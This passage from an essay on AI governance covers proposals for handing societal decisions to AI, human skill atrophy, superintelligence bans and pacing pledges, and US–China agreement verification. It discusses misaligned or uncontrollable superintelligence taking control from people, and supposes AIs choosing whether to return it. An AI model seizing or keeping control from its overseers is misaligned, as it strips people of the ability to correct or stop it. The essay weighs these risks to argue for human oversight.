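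Other proposals assume that people will hand over some decisions and may want them back. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* gives several reasons AIs might return control voluntarily. They might conclude that people had handed over too soon, finish an urgent task such as dealing with a rogue superintelligence, or find that they could not make themselves trustworthy enough for the next stage. Even a misaligned AI might be honest enough to say that people should take over again. The post therefore advises against dismantling human institutions during a handoff.

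A reader replied that this would not be enough, because institutions can formally survive while the people in them forget how to do the work. Reviewing a machine's plan doesn't teach an official to make one. If a tenth of a central bank's staff leave every year, only about a third of those who once set rates without the machine will still be there after ten years. The loss would also be hard to notice, since nobody would have a reason to test the staff while the machine was working well.

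Aviation offers a partial remedy. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automatic systems could weaken their ability to recover from trouble. A rate committee could similarly choose its own rate each month before seeing the machine's. This would take some time, but parliament would learn whether the committee could still do the job. Rost's proposal that a machine's authority should lapse unless people renew it would work better with such evidence.

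### Slowing down, and who would have to agree

A slowdown or a ban would take effect before anyone depended on a superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supported building it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked for less in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the first of these, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

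The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced that month, would go further. Common Dreams reports that it would prohibit the development and deployment of superintelligence, pause other advanced AI development until federal safety rules existed, and create a cabinet-level agency. In late November Sanders was still urging the new Democratic majority to pass such measures. Bills that haven't passed when Congress's term ends in early January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced. The companies' pledges were voluntary, as was the White House accord that six of them signed in September.

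On 22 November, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of AI that improved itself without limits, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He still thought AI could give everyone more agency if the whole industry left its "default path".

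The Free Press Journal's *'Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI'* notes that Wang did not say whether Meta was on that path. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that Wang did not promise that Meta would slow down or ask the government to intervene. The complaint seems fair, because if nobody could control such a superintelligence, refusing to hand over control would mean not building one, and Wang did not say that Meta would refrain.

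In a follow-up post, which ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reproduces, he said the path was "not inevitable". He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and that Mark Zuckerberg wanted all AI companies to use most of their computing power to serve people instead of making AI improve itself. But limiting the share of computing power used for self-improvement would still let the amount grow. If a company reserves 10% for self-improvement and its total computing power grows fivefold, the amount for self-improvement also grows fivefold.

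The usual objection to restraint is that someone less careful will go ahead anyway. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries limit AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose citizens have the least influence. Many Americans who oppose a slowdown say that China would develop advanced AI first. Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, answers that China faces the same danger and that it makes no sense to give up on an agreement too early.

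The objection is stronger against a country acting alone than against an agreement. It also depends on the winner of the race being able to control what it built. Otherwise, a country that raced ahead to keep power from a rival would lose that power to a machine. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research but leave today's safe applications available. Verification is central to the plan because the two governments don't trust each other.

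The freight firms show when such an agreement could last. Suppose they all promise to keep their reviewers, and one firm secretly drops them. It gains $14,000 in the first month. If its rivals then find out and do the same, it earns $10,000 a month less than it would have under the agreement, so by the end of the third month it is worse off for having cheated. For an agreement between countries to last, violations would have to be as easy to detect, and none could bring a permanent advantage. A government that thought one secret training run could give its rival a lasting lead would have much less reason to keep its promise.
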